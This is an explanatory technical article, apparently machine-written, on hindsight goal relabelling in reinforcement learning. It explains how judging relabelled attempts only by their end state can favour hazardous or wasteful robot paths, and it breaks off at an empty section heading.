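# Hindsight goal relabelling that judges success by the end state and ignores the path

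## How hindsight relabelling turns a missed goal into a training success

Hindsight goal relabelling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. It suits programs that take a goal as input, such as a robot arm controller that must push a box to a given spot on a table. Most early attempts miss. The technique replaces the goal in the record of a missed attempt with a place the box did reach, then trains the controller as though that place had been the target.

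*Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER; Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of hindsight relabelling that most later work builds on. It is still the default, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls it "ubiquitous" for tasks with yes/no success. Success in HER depends only on the state an attempt reached, so an attempt in which the arm swept a glass off the table can pass as easily as a clean one.

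### States, goals and rewards

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, a list of numbers describing the situation. For the robot arm, these are the angles and velocities of the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The sequence of states and actions in an episode, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, is its trajectory, or path.

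After each action the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The agent is trained to maximize the average total reward per episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.98$, so a reward fifty steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight.

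A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes a requested goal $g$ as a second input, so one trained network can serve many goals. Many algorithms also learn a Q-function, $Q(s, a, g)$, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing $g$. These algorithms train on random batches of past steps drawn from a large store called a replay buffer. Each entry holds a state, the action, the reward, the next state and the goal.

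A goal usually concerns only part of the state. If the goal is to have a box on a certain spot, the angle of the robot arm's elbow joint doesn't matter. The achieved-goal map $\varphi$ takes a state and returns the goal which that state counts as reaching. For the arm, $\varphi(s)$ is the position of the box in state $s$. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote the map as $m$. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $\varphi$ and defines the reward as 1 if $\varphi(s) = g$ and 0 otherwise. In physical tasks, $\varphi(s)$ only has to be within a tolerance of $g$. In the 2017 robot experiments, a push counted as successful if the box ended less than 7 cm from the target.

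### Why a yes/no reward is hard to learn from

A reward of this kind is easy to write down, but an untrained agent almost never earns it. Andrychowicz and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that flips bits at random will in practice receive −1 every time, and identical rewards give no information about which action was better. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function with a neural network, solved the problem only up to 13 bits on its own, but up to 50 bits with hindsight relabelling.

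The older remedy is a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer. It would work for the bit strings but failed on the robot arm, where Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between box and target. None of these rewards let the agent solve any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggested that this was because a shaped reward differs from the success condition the designer cares about, and because it penalises moves in the wrong direction, which can discourage exploration. In some runs the agent learned to leave the box alone, since touching it clumsily brought a lower reward than doing nothing.

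### The procedure, step by step

HER keeps the yes/no reward and changes the goal in the record instead. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a starting state and a goal $g$, and the agent acts for that goal until the episode ends.
2. Every step of the episode goes into the replay buffer with the goal $g$ and the reward it earned under $g$.
3. For each step, the program picks a state $s_k$ that the same episode reached and computes a substitute goal, $g' = \varphi(s_k)$.
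4. It stores a second copy of the step with $g'$ in place of $g$ and a recomputed reward: 0 if $\varphi(s_{t+1})$ matches $g'$, and −1 if it does not.
5. The learning algorithm draws a random batch of original and relabelled steps and updates the Q-function and the policy.

Suppose the target is 30 cm from the box's starting point and the arm pushes the box only 20 cm. Under the original goal, every step gets a reward of −1. When the goal is changed to 20 cm, the step on which the box arrives gets 0, so the algorithm has a difference in reward to learn from. The original and relabelled copies contain the same states and actions. Some implementations store each step once and substitute the goal later. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) describes HER as rewriting the goal with some probability when it draws a step from the buffer. This has the same kind of effect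 on training.

Learning about 20 cm helps with 30 cm because the goal is an input to the network, and the network can generalise from one value to a neighbouring one. The substitute goals also get harder as the agent improves. At first they are places that random actions can reach, and later they lie closer to the goals the designer wants.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. Their base algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), which pairs a Q-function with a separate policy network, solved none of the tasks without HER. Adding a bonus for visiting new states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly, and it did better than without HER even when every episode had the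 same goal. They then moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two out of five trials. After they retrained it with noise in the position readings, it succeeded in five out of five. Ten trials are few, but they suggest that the learned behaviour was not an artefact of the simulator.

### Choosing the substitute goal

Step 3 does not specify which reached state to use. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the episode, so $g' = \varphi(s_T)$. The "future" strategy picks $k$ random states that came after the step being relabelled and makes one relabelled copy for each. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared these two with looser choices, including states drawn from anywhere in training. Almost every strategy handled pushing and pick-and-place; the exception was the one that drew on the whole of training. Only "future", with $k$ at 4 or 8, came close to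 perfect on sliding. Performance fell when $k$ was above 8, because the relabelled copies left too small a share of steps with their original goals.

The two strategies take the substitute goal from different places but apply the same test. A step receives a reward of 0 if $s_{t+1}$ maps to $g'$, regardless of any earlier state. When the goal comes from the middle of an episode, the steps leading up to it become a shorter attempt with its own final state, so "final-state relabelling" accurately describes both strategies.

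### Why changing the goal is legitimate

The recorded state, action and next state remain accurate when the goal is relabelled, because the transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ does not depend on the goal $g$. The goal affects which action the agent chooses and which reward it gets, but not how the world responds to the action, so only the reward needs recomputing. If the agent had made the same movements while pursuing the 20 cm mark, the box would have slid in the same way. This would no longer hold if something in the environment responded to the goal, for example a helpful person who nudges the box towards a target shown on a screen.

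An agent pursuing $g'$ might have chosen other actions, so the relabelled data do not show how the current policy behaves for $g'$. Matthews and colleagues describe the relabelled trajectory as becoming "off-policy". HER therefore needs a learning algorithm, such as DQN or DDPG, that accepts data from a policy other than the one it is training.

Lei and colleagues note that HER can bias training, and they list several proposed corrections. One source of bias is that the substitute goal depends on how the attempt turned out, which is a problem when chance affects the outcome. If a certain push lands the box on a far corner one time in ten, relabelling assigns the far corner as the goal for the lucky attempts and other goals for the rest. Taken alone, the relabelled data for the far corner would make the push look reliable.

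### Goals as tests on a single state

Hindsight relabelling assumes that a state alone determines whether a goal has been met. Andrychowicz and colleagues assumed that every goal corresponds to a function $f_g$ that returns 1 for states satisfying the goal and 0 for the rest. Matthews and colleagues state the current form as two assumptions, that each goal has a binary reward and that a function maps each state to the unique goal it achieves. They note that the second assumption fails in their version of Craftax, a survival game with 512 possible goals such as collecting one piece of wood or standing next to a furnace, because a single state often satisfies several goals at once.

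*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) loosens the assumption in a different way. Many recent benchmarks use the whole state as the goal, so a relabelled cube-moving attempt counts as a success only if the robot's joints and gripper match too. The paper adds an input that marks which coordinates matter. A reached state then counts as evidence for every set of goal states that contains it, though success is still judged from that one state. On manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 24.5% to 55.0%, close to the 60.6% obtained by training on the official task coordinates alone. In a simple maze, where the state holds little besides position, the change made no difference.

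Even at the end of the path, $\varphi$ can discard information that matters. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) studied agents that follow a chain of intermediate goals. An agent trained only to reach the next goal may arrive in a state from which it cannot reach the following one, for instance at the right place with the wrong velocity. The velocity is part of the final state, but $\varphi$ discards it. To address this, they gave the agent the next two goals at once, which in most of their tests made training more stable and reduced the data needed.

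### Estimating value or copying actions

HER is a form of value-based relabelling: relabelled steps serve to estimate future reward, and the policy then favours the actions with the highest estimates. In DQN the estimate $Q(s_t, a_t, g')$ moves towards the target

$$r'_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a, g'),$$

where $r'_t$ is the recomputed reward. Each update carries information one step backwards from the state that reached $g'$. It also lets the algorithm combine pieces of different attempts, since the best next action need not be the one that the agent took.

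Supervised relabelling drops the value estimate altogether. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, start from the observation that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach its own last state. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), takes every pair of moments in an attempt, $h$ steps apart, and records $a_t$ as the right action in state $s_t$ for an agent that wants to be in $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps. An attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, collects new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The objective is the probability of being at the goal when time runs out:

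$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[P_{\pi}(s_T = g)\right].$$

The objective $J$ does not reward shorter paths. Ghosh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a dependable route scores higher than a risky shortcut. They acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout paths, though its paths on their benchmarks were fairly direct. They also prove that if the environment has no randomness and the data cover every state and action, a policy that fits the relabelled data perfectly maximises $J$.

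Value-based relabelling with HER's usual reward does penalise the length of a path, but nothing else about it. The reward is −1 per step until arrival, so a path that arrives on its fifth step totals −4 before discounting, and one that arrives on its twentieth totals −19. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, accordingly interpret the Q-function under this reward as a negative count of the steps remaining.

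The evidence is mixed on whether copying or relabelled Q-learning reaches goals better. Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks against HER combined with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and against an algorithm without relabelling. GCSL did as well as or better than both on most tasks and slightly worse on door opening. Zhang and Stadie found that relabelled Q-learning did better than copying. They also found that adding a copying term to Q-learning made it worse, unless the term applied only to actions that the Q-function rated as bringing the agent closer to the goal. The choice of reward may explain part of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues gave their HER baseline a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Zhang and Stadie report that rewards of −1 and 0 work significantly better than 0 and 1.

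### Cost and the constrained decision problem

Neither method has a term for harm. Research on safe reinforcement learning usually supplies one as a second number, separate from the reward. A cost function $c(s, a)$ gives each step a value of zero or more, for example 1 whenever the arm hits something and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum over its steps:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t).$$

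The constrained decision problem, known in the literature as a constrained Markov decision process, then asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa,$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the framework to Altman's work of 1999, and the undiscounted form above follows *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other researchers discount both sums. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, do so in their main definition, but they point out that many safety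 tasks set the limit on a plain total per episode, and that the limit and the sum must be on the same scale.

The constraint applies to an average, so with $\kappa = 1$, a policy that runs nine episodes with zero cost and then one with a cost of 10 satisfies it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the formulation gives a statistical guarantee but does not rule out individual violations.

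Replacing the goal $g$ with $g'$ during relabelling changes a step's reward but not its cost, because the cost function $c(s, a)$ does not take the goal as input.

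## How an unsafe or wasteful path gets rewarded

Suppose a robot arm tries twice to move a box to a target and both times leaves it on the same wrong spot, but on the second attempt it also knocks a glass off the table. Hindsight relabelling makes that spot the new goal for both attempts and counts both as successes.

### One state decides the label

HER's success test, $f_g(s)$, takes only one state as input. Take two trajectories, possibly of different lengths, that end in states $s_T$ and $\tilde{s}_T$ with $\varphi(s_T) = \varphi(\tilde{s}_T)$. Relabelling with the final state gives both of them the goal $g' = \varphi(s_T)$, and

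$$f_{g'}(s_T) = f_{g'}(\tilde{s}_T) = 1.$$

The earlier states and actions do not appear in this equation, so differences in them cannot change the label. An attempt also cannot fail the test, because the program set the goal to match where the attempt ended. Lei and colleagues write that relabelled steps have positive rewards "by construction".

The standard of success this implies can be written down exactly. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that observed behaviour serves, to work out which goal best explains a finished trajectory. They found that this goal is always the last state if the reward's only term is a penalty of minus infinity for being anywhere other than the goal $g$ when time runs out. A trajectory's total reward $R_g(\tau)$ is then 0 if $s_T = g$ and $-\infty$ otherwise,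 so the last state is the only candidate left. A 4-step path and a 40-step path that end at $g$ both total 0, whatever happened on the way. Eysenbach and colleagues comment that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

HER's usual reward also penalizes time taken, but it has no term for breaking the glass either. The published success rates leave out such damage too. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box was close enough to the target at the end of the episode, so a policy that broke a glass on every attempt could have scored 100%.

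### Three faults that the test lets through

An unsafe path can lead to an acceptable end. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must move an object to a certain place with a glass bottle in the way. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) gives an example from biology, where a sequence of interventions can turn a cell into the desired type but take it through a tumour-forming state on the way.

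A full description of the final state would include the broken bottle, but $\varphi$ returns only the position of the object. Even a full description can leave out other harm. A robot that crosses a forbidden room can finish in exactly the same state as one that went around it, unless the designer adds a record of the visit to the state.

A risky path that does no harm by luck also gets labelled a success. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small maze with a patch that had a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER learned to take the short route past the patch. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER is unbiased in environments without randomness, so this error cannot arise there.

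A path can also be wasteful without harming anything. The arm may push the box in a long curve, or accelerate and brake hard when a gentle push would do. HER's step penalty accounts for the extra length, but not for wasted energy or motor wear. Two pushes that each take 20 steps get the same score even if one uses three times the energy.

Finally, the end state may itself be unsafe. If an attempt leaves the box balanced over the edge of the table, relabelling turns that position into a goal and trains the agent to reach it. The goal-conditioned policy will use this skill only if someone later requests that position, or a nearby goal that the network has not learned to tell apart from it.

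This fault depends on where the goals come from. In the method of Matthews and colleagues, the agent learns about every goal on a fixed list from every step, even if nobody commanded the goal and the attempt never reached it. The agent would therefore train constantly on any unsafe condition on the list, but the designer writes the list and can leave such conditions off. HER takes its substitute goals from the states that attempts reach, so the designer has to add a filter to exclude any of them.

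Cao and colleagues use such a filter when training on a fixed set of recorded arm movements around an obstacle, which has an unsafe area $o$ marked around it. Their program relabels an attempt only if its last state lies outside $o$, and otherwise keeps the original goal. This stops an attempt that finished in the unsafe area from becoming a demonstration of how to get there. However, the filter checks only the last state, so an attempt that cut through the unsafe area and came out again passes. The substitute goal can be any later state of the attempt, so a point inside the area can still become a goal if the attempt then left the area.

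The gap may have mattered little in their data. Li and Zitnik point out that the obstacles in those training environments were impassable, so no recorded attempt went straight through one. An attempt could still enter the margin around an obstacle, which the cost function counts as unsafe. Cao and colleagues rely on a separate recovery policy to keep the path safe. It takes over when the predicted cost is too high.

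### Two routes to the same place

Ignoring the path can reverse the ranking of two attempts. For example, an agent on a grid can reach cell A by two routes. The short one takes 4 moves and passes through a hazard, while the safe one takes 8 moves. The designer wants a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering the hazard. In two attempts to reach a different cell, the agent ends up in A instead, once by each route. The program then relabels both attempts with A as the goal.

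| | Short route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 4 | 8 | |
| Times in the hazard | 1 | 0 | |
| Intended reward | −4 − 10 = −14 | −8 | Safe |
| Relabelled, goal term alone | −4 | −8 | Short |
| Relabelled, hazard penalty kept | −4 − 10 = −14 | −8 | Safe |

The totals in the table subtract 1 for every move, including the last. HER's usual reward gives 0 for the move that reaches the goal, so using it would raise every total by one without changing their order.

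The third row from the bottom shows the designer's ranking. When the program recomputes the reward from the goal alone, the step into the hazard receives −1 like any other step, and the short route scores higher by 4. When the program also includes the hazard penalty, the original ranking returns. Both relabelled rows use the same substitute goal, so the error comes from dropping the path terms, not from replacing the goal.

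HER does not require anyone to drop them. The algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues published takes as input any reward function $r(s, a, g)$ of state, action and goal, and lists the yes/no reward only as an example. A designer could supply

$$r(s_t, a_t, g) = -1 - 10 \cdot h(s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the action leads into the hazard and 0 otherwise, with the attempt ending on arrival at $g$. The relabelling step would then run exactly as before.

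The order does not always reverse. Let the hazardous route take $n_h$ moves, the safe route $n_s$ moves, and let the penalty be $p$. The designer prefers the safe route if $n_s < n_h + p$, and the goal term alone prefers the hazardous route if $n_h < n_s$. The ranking reverses only when both hold:

$$n_h < n_s < n_h + p.$$

In the example this is 4 < 8 < 14. If the hazardous route were the longer one, the step penalty alone would reject it. If the hazard penalty were only 3, the designer would also prefer the short route, at −7 against −8. Dropping the hazard penalty therefore causes harm when the hazard is on a shortcut and the time saved is worth less than the harm. Obstacles often create this situation, since going round them usually takes longer. Cao and colleagues illustrate it with a pushing task in which the ordinary policy takes the shortest path to the goal and runs into the obstacle.

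### Where the penalty drops out in practice

A designer can write a hazard penalty into the environment and still lose it during relabelling because of how the software passes information. Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* documents an interface for simulated robot tasks that supports HER. The environment must provide a function that recomputes the reward from the achieved goal, the desired goal, and a dictionary called "info" that holds any other information.

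In a grid world, the achieved goal is the agent's own position, which is all the reward function needs to check whether a step landed in the hazard. When an arm pushes a box, the achieved goal is the box's position, which does not show whether the arm's elbow hit a shelf. The Farama Foundation tells designers who want reward terms that do not depend on the goal to put the necessary values in "info".

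Whether those values survive relabelling depends on the learning library. Stable Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, has an option called `copy_info_dict`. According to Stable Baselines3's *HER*, the option is off by default, and turning it on may slow training down. When it is off, the code in Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer* passes the reward function an empty dictionary for every relabelled step. A reward function that requires a collision entry will then stop with an error, which alerts the designer. One that treats a missing entry as "no collision" will drop the penalty without any warning.

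Steps stored with their original goals keep their recorded rewards, including the penalty. But by default the library uses four relabelled steps for each original one, so 80% of each training batch has a recomputed reward.

In the grid example, the remaining 20% would not be enough to make the safe route score higher. Suppose that, for goal A, one in five of the training examples for the hazardous step carries the intended −11 and the other four carry −1. A Q-function fitted to all five settles near their average, −3, so the short route scores −6 and still beats the safe route's −8. The originals would have to make up more than 40% of the examples for the safe route to score higher. In real training, the mixture differs from goal to goal and the network generalises between goals, so this threshold is only a rough guide, but a penalty that appears only in the original examples can still be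 too diluted to change the choice of route.

ubi-coro's *State-Based Global Pushing Environment* shows the option in use. In this simulator, magnetically levitated movers push objects across a floor of tiles. By default a collision costs 10, each step costs 0.01, and the reward for bringing the object to its target without a collision is 1. A collision thus costs as much as 1,000 steps. The example code turns `copy_info_dict` on, so that the recorded collisions carry over to relabelled steps and the program need not run its expensive collision check again.

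A collision also ends the episode in this environment, so no attempt can crash and then reach its target. The object's position at the moment of the crash can still become a hindsight goal, and that position may be harmless, since the mover might have hit a wall while the object was in the middle of the floor. Because the collision is recorded, the final step keeps its penalty of 10 under the new goal. If the reward function received no collision entry and assumed there had been no crash, the same step would earn the success reward.

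### Copying and value learning fail differently

The effect of a wrongly labelled path depends on how the agent learns. Suppose the data contain ten attempts that start at the same fork and end in A. Nine take the short route through the hazard, and one takes the safe route.

Supervised relabelling trains the policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If $q$ is the probability that the policy takes the short route at the fork, training maximises

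$$9 \log q + \log(1 - q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $9/q = 1/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.9$. If the network fits the data well, the trained policy takes the hazardous route about 90% of the time.

The expression contains no reward, so restoring the hazard penalty would not change it. It also omits the length of the route, so if the nine attempts had instead reached A by a 20-move detour, the policy would take the detour 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues make the same criticism of GCSL, the copying method of Ghosh and colleagues. They say it accounts only for success at the end of the episode and ignores the individual steps.

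The proportions in the data therefore matter a lot, and random exploration tends to favour short routes. An agent that picks at random among four directions follows a given 4-move route one time in 256 and a given 8-move route one time in 65,536. Repeating the training cycle does not help, because the policy takes the short route nine times in ten and so generates the next round's data in the same proportions.

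The 90% figure assumes that the policy's only inputs are the state and the goal. GCSL also records how many steps remained before the goal was due. A policy with that extra input would take the safe route when the goal is to be in A after 8 moves, and the hazardous route every time when the goal is to be there after 4. It would still have no information about the hazard, and would avoid it in the 8-move case only because the safe route happens to take 8 moves.

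*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies a related limit. GCSL uses relabelled attempts only as positive examples, and never treats missing the original goal as evidence against the actions taken. The paper proposes adding that negative feedback, which would help with actions that lead to the wrong place. It would not penalise an attempt that reached its original goal by going through the hazard.

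Under value-based relabelling, the policy takes the action with the highest value, however often each route appears in the data. With a reward of −1 per move and no hazard penalty, an accurate Q-function values the short route at −4, the safe route at −8 and a 20-move detour at −20. The policy therefore avoids the detour even if nine out of ten attempts followed it. On the same ten attempts, it takes the hazardous shortcut every time, whereas the copying policy took it nine times in ten.

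The difference between copying and value learning is larger when most of the data are safe. If one attempt goes through the hazard and nine go round it, copying goes through the hazard about 10% of the time. Value learning without the penalty goes through it every time, because a single attempt is enough to reveal the shorter route. The data don't have to contain the whole hazardous route, since value learning can join an attempt that stopped in the hazard to another that started there and went on to A.

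Value learning can also use the penalty once someone restores it. The Q-values become −14 and −8, and the policy takes the safe route every time, even if only one attempt in ten did so. This assumes that the Q-function is accurate, which is hard to achieve with a neural network trained on one example. For a copying policy, a designer has to change the data instead, by removing bad attempts, giving them less weight, or marking them as bad.

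Cao and colleagues start from a method that trains an agent to copy past attempts, weighted by several factors. One factor gives less weight to attempts that took longer to reach the substitute goal, which makes the agent less likely to copy detours but more likely to copy hazardous shortcuts.

### Which costs carry over to the new goal

If the penalty for a step depends only on the state and the action, the path terms are easy to keep because the program can copy the recorded penalty.

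A single step's cost can be copied when the step is relabelled, but the total for an episode cannot. Suppose an agent enters a hazard on step 8 of a ten-step attempt, and the program relabels step 1 so that its goal is the place the agent reached on step 5. The shorter attempt, from step 1 to step 5, avoided the hazard. If the program copied the total cost of the whole episode, it would wrongly assign the cost from step 8 to this shorter attempt. The relabelled attempt should include only the costs between the relabelled step and the arrival at the new goal.

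Predictions of future cost need the goal as well. Cao and colleagues define the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then following policy $\pi$ towards goal $g$, as

$$Q_C^{\pi}(s, a, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ g\right].$$

The cost function inside the sum doesn't take the goal as input, but the goal influences every action after the first and therefore which costs the agent will incur. For example, suppose a corridor has a hazard three cells to the agent's right, and moving one cell to the right has a recorded cost of 0. If the goal is that next cell, the expected future cost is also 0, because the agent can stop there. If the goal is beyond the hazard and the corridor is the only way to reach it, the agent still has to cross the hazard after the same move. When the goal is changed, the program can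 reuse the recorded cost, but the learning algorithm has to estimate the future cost under the new goal.

In other tasks, the penalty for a step depends on what the agent was asked to do. Suppose someone asks the arm to move a box without touching anything else, and the arm bumps a glass, which slides 5 cm to the left. If relabelling turns this into a successful attempt at moving the glass 5 cm to the left, touching the glass becomes a necessary part of the task. Copying the old penalty would then punish the action that achieved the new goal. If the arm also touched the box, which the original request allowed, that contact becomes a violation.

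The cost function here, $c(s, a, g)$, depends on the goal, so the program has to recompute the cost along with the reward. This requires a record of which object the arm touched at each step. A stored cost of 0 or 1 is not enough, because it was computed for the old goal and doesn't identify the object.

A request can also specify places the agent must avoid. Li and Zitnik give the examples of a household robot adapting to rearranged furniture and a treatment planner for which the dangerous intermediate cell states differ between patients. In their method, the user names a goal and a set of avoid-regions, and the training program chooses avoid-regions in hindsight too. It makes two copies of each recorded trajectory, with the same states and actions but different avoid-regions. It labels the copy 1 if the trajectory stayed out of those regions and 0 if it entered them.

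## The case for judging relabelled attempts by their end state alone

Li and Zitnik's labels depend on someone naming the regions to avoid. Final-state relabelling needs only the achieved-goal map $\varphi$. A good argument for requiring nothing more is that relabelling only has to teach the agent which goals it can reach and how, while discounting deals with wasted steps and a separate component deals with safety.

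### What a relabelled attempt proves

If an arm knocks over a glass while moving a box to a certain spot, the attempt still shows that the arm can get the box there. The relabelled record is accurate because it describes only the actions and the place they led to.

Throwing away a bad attempt would also lose a lot of useful data. If the arm hits the glass on step 30 of 50, the first 29 steps are clean, and the last 20 may show how to finish the push.

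One success does not show how often the same actions would succeed. Ghosh and colleagues argue that their objective favours "more stable and safe" behaviour over risky shorter paths, but "safe" here means likely to reach the goal. Hazards that stop the agent therefore lower the agent's score on this objective, but breaking the glass has no effect if the arm still reaches the goal.

### Learning without cost labels

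To label costs, someone has to decide in advance what counts as harm and provide a way to detect it. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* describes a robot sent to a distant planet, where designers cannot foresee the terrain or every goal worth pursuing. Communication is too slow for a person to supervise, but the robot can still record where each attempt ended.

End-state labels also make random behaviour usable as training data. In *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on fixed sets of attempts by a random policy. The agents scored 1 for each step spent at the goal. In a task of moving a point to a target, agents that copied the recorded actions without relabelling scored 1.37 on average, while those trained with GCSL, which copies after relabelling, scored 30.80. In a task of reaching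 a position with a robot arm, the averages were 0.84 and 38.26.

The gain was much smaller on harder tasks. When the arm had to push an object, GCSL scored 5.01 with random data and 28.56 with a trained policy's attempts. Random movements rarely push anything far, so relabelling them produces few useful examples.

In three of the easier tasks, though, Yang and colleagues found that HER and their own method did better with random data than with expert data. They suggest that the random attempts covered more of the space. Wider coverage would also mean more visits to any hazard the agent can enter.

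### Discounting as a remedy for detours

GCSL gives every relabelled attempt equal weight, so it copies detours as readily as direct routes. Yang and colleagues saw this in the point-moving task, where GCSL learned to reach its targets by roundabout paths. Their remedy is weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning (WGCSL), which still copies recorded actions but gives some of them more weight. For an action $a_t$ and a goal $g' = \varphi(s_i)$ that the attempt reached at step $i$, training maximises the average of

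$$w_{t,i} \, \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g'),$$

where the weight has three factors:

$$w_{t,i} = \gamma^{\,i-t} \cdot \min\!\left(e^{A(s_t, a_t, g')},\, 10\right) \cdot \epsilon\big(A(s_t, a_t, g')\big).$$

The first factor is the discount raised to the number of steps between the action and the arrival at $g'$, so the action counts less the longer the attempt took to get there.

The second factor depends on the advantage $A$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state:

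$$A(s_t, a_t, g') = r'_t + \gamma V_{g'}(s_{t+1}) - V_{g'}(s_t).$$

Here $r'_t$ is the recomputed reward, and $V_{g'}(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its current policy towards $g'$. An average action has an advantage of 0 and a factor of 1. An advantage of 1 raises the factor to about 2.7, and one of −1 lowers it to about 0.37. The cap of 10 keeps training numerically stable.

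The third factor, $\epsilon$, is 1 if the advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 otherwise. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of recent advantages exceed it. Yang and colleagues added this factor for cases where the data contain several good routes. If half the attempts go left around a table and half go right, a policy that averages their directions will drive straight into it. The rising threshold pushes the policy towards one route.

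The discount factor has a theoretical basis. GCSL counts only whether the agent is at the goal at the end, while reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise discounted total reward, which favours early arrival. Yang and colleagues proved that GCSL's objective is a lower bound on a stand-in for that total, and that weighting by the discount factor tightens the bound. When they added the three factors to GCSL one at a time, each improved the results, and the two based on advantage helped more than the discount. With all three, the return on the random point-moving data rose from 30.80 to 44.30.

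Discounting alone corrects only mildly for detours, so the advantage factors have to provide the rest of the correction. Suppose nine attempts reach a goal by a 20-move detour and one gets there in 8 moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability that a policy fitted to these data starts on the detour falls from 90% to 72%.

Value-based relabelling doesn't need this repair, because Zhang and Stadie showed that a reward of −1 per step already makes the Q-function reflect the number of steps remaining. Both kinds of relabelling can therefore discourage wasted steps, but neither the repair nor the per-step reward accounts for wasted energy.

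### Why a preference for speed strengthens hazardous shortcuts

WGCSL's weights measure speed, and a hazardous shortcut is fast. In the grid example, the route through the hazard takes 4 moves and the safe route takes 8. With a discount of 0.9, the first move of the short route has a weight of $0.9^4 = 0.656$ and the first move of the safe route has a weight of $0.9^8 = 0.430$. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the policy takes the short route with probability

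$$\frac{0.656}{0.656 + 0.430} \approx 0.60.$$

Unweighted GCSL would take it half the time. The size of the effect depends on the discount, and with $\gamma = 0.98$ the share is only 52%.

The advantage factors have a much stronger effect in the same direction. Suppose the agent stays in cell A after arriving and earns 1 per step there, with no penalty for the hazard. The short route is then worth $0.9^4 / (1 - 0.9) = 6.56$ from the fork, and the safe route is worth 4.30. If the current policy picks each route half the time, its average is 5.43, so the first move has an advantage of +1.13 on the short route and −1.13 on the safe route.

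| Factors in use | Weight, short route | Weight, safe route | Probability of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCSL) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Discount | 0.656 | 0.430 | 60% |
| Discount and advantage | 2.03 | 0.139 | 94% |
| All three | 2.03 | 0.007 | Over 99% |

The last row assumes that only the short route's first move clears the threshold. The calculation also assumes an accurate value function.

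Zhang and Stadie's rule of copying only the actions that bring the agent closer to the goal has the same weakness, because the step into the hazard brings the agent closer to A.

Slow, careful movement is also penalized. An arm that slows down beside a fragile object takes more steps than one that rushes past, so its actions get lower weights even though both follow the same line.

Because the advantage is calculated from a reward, a designer could add a hazard penalty to that reward, which would then affect which actions the policy copies. But attempts would no longer be judged by their end state alone.

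### Hazards that stop the agent

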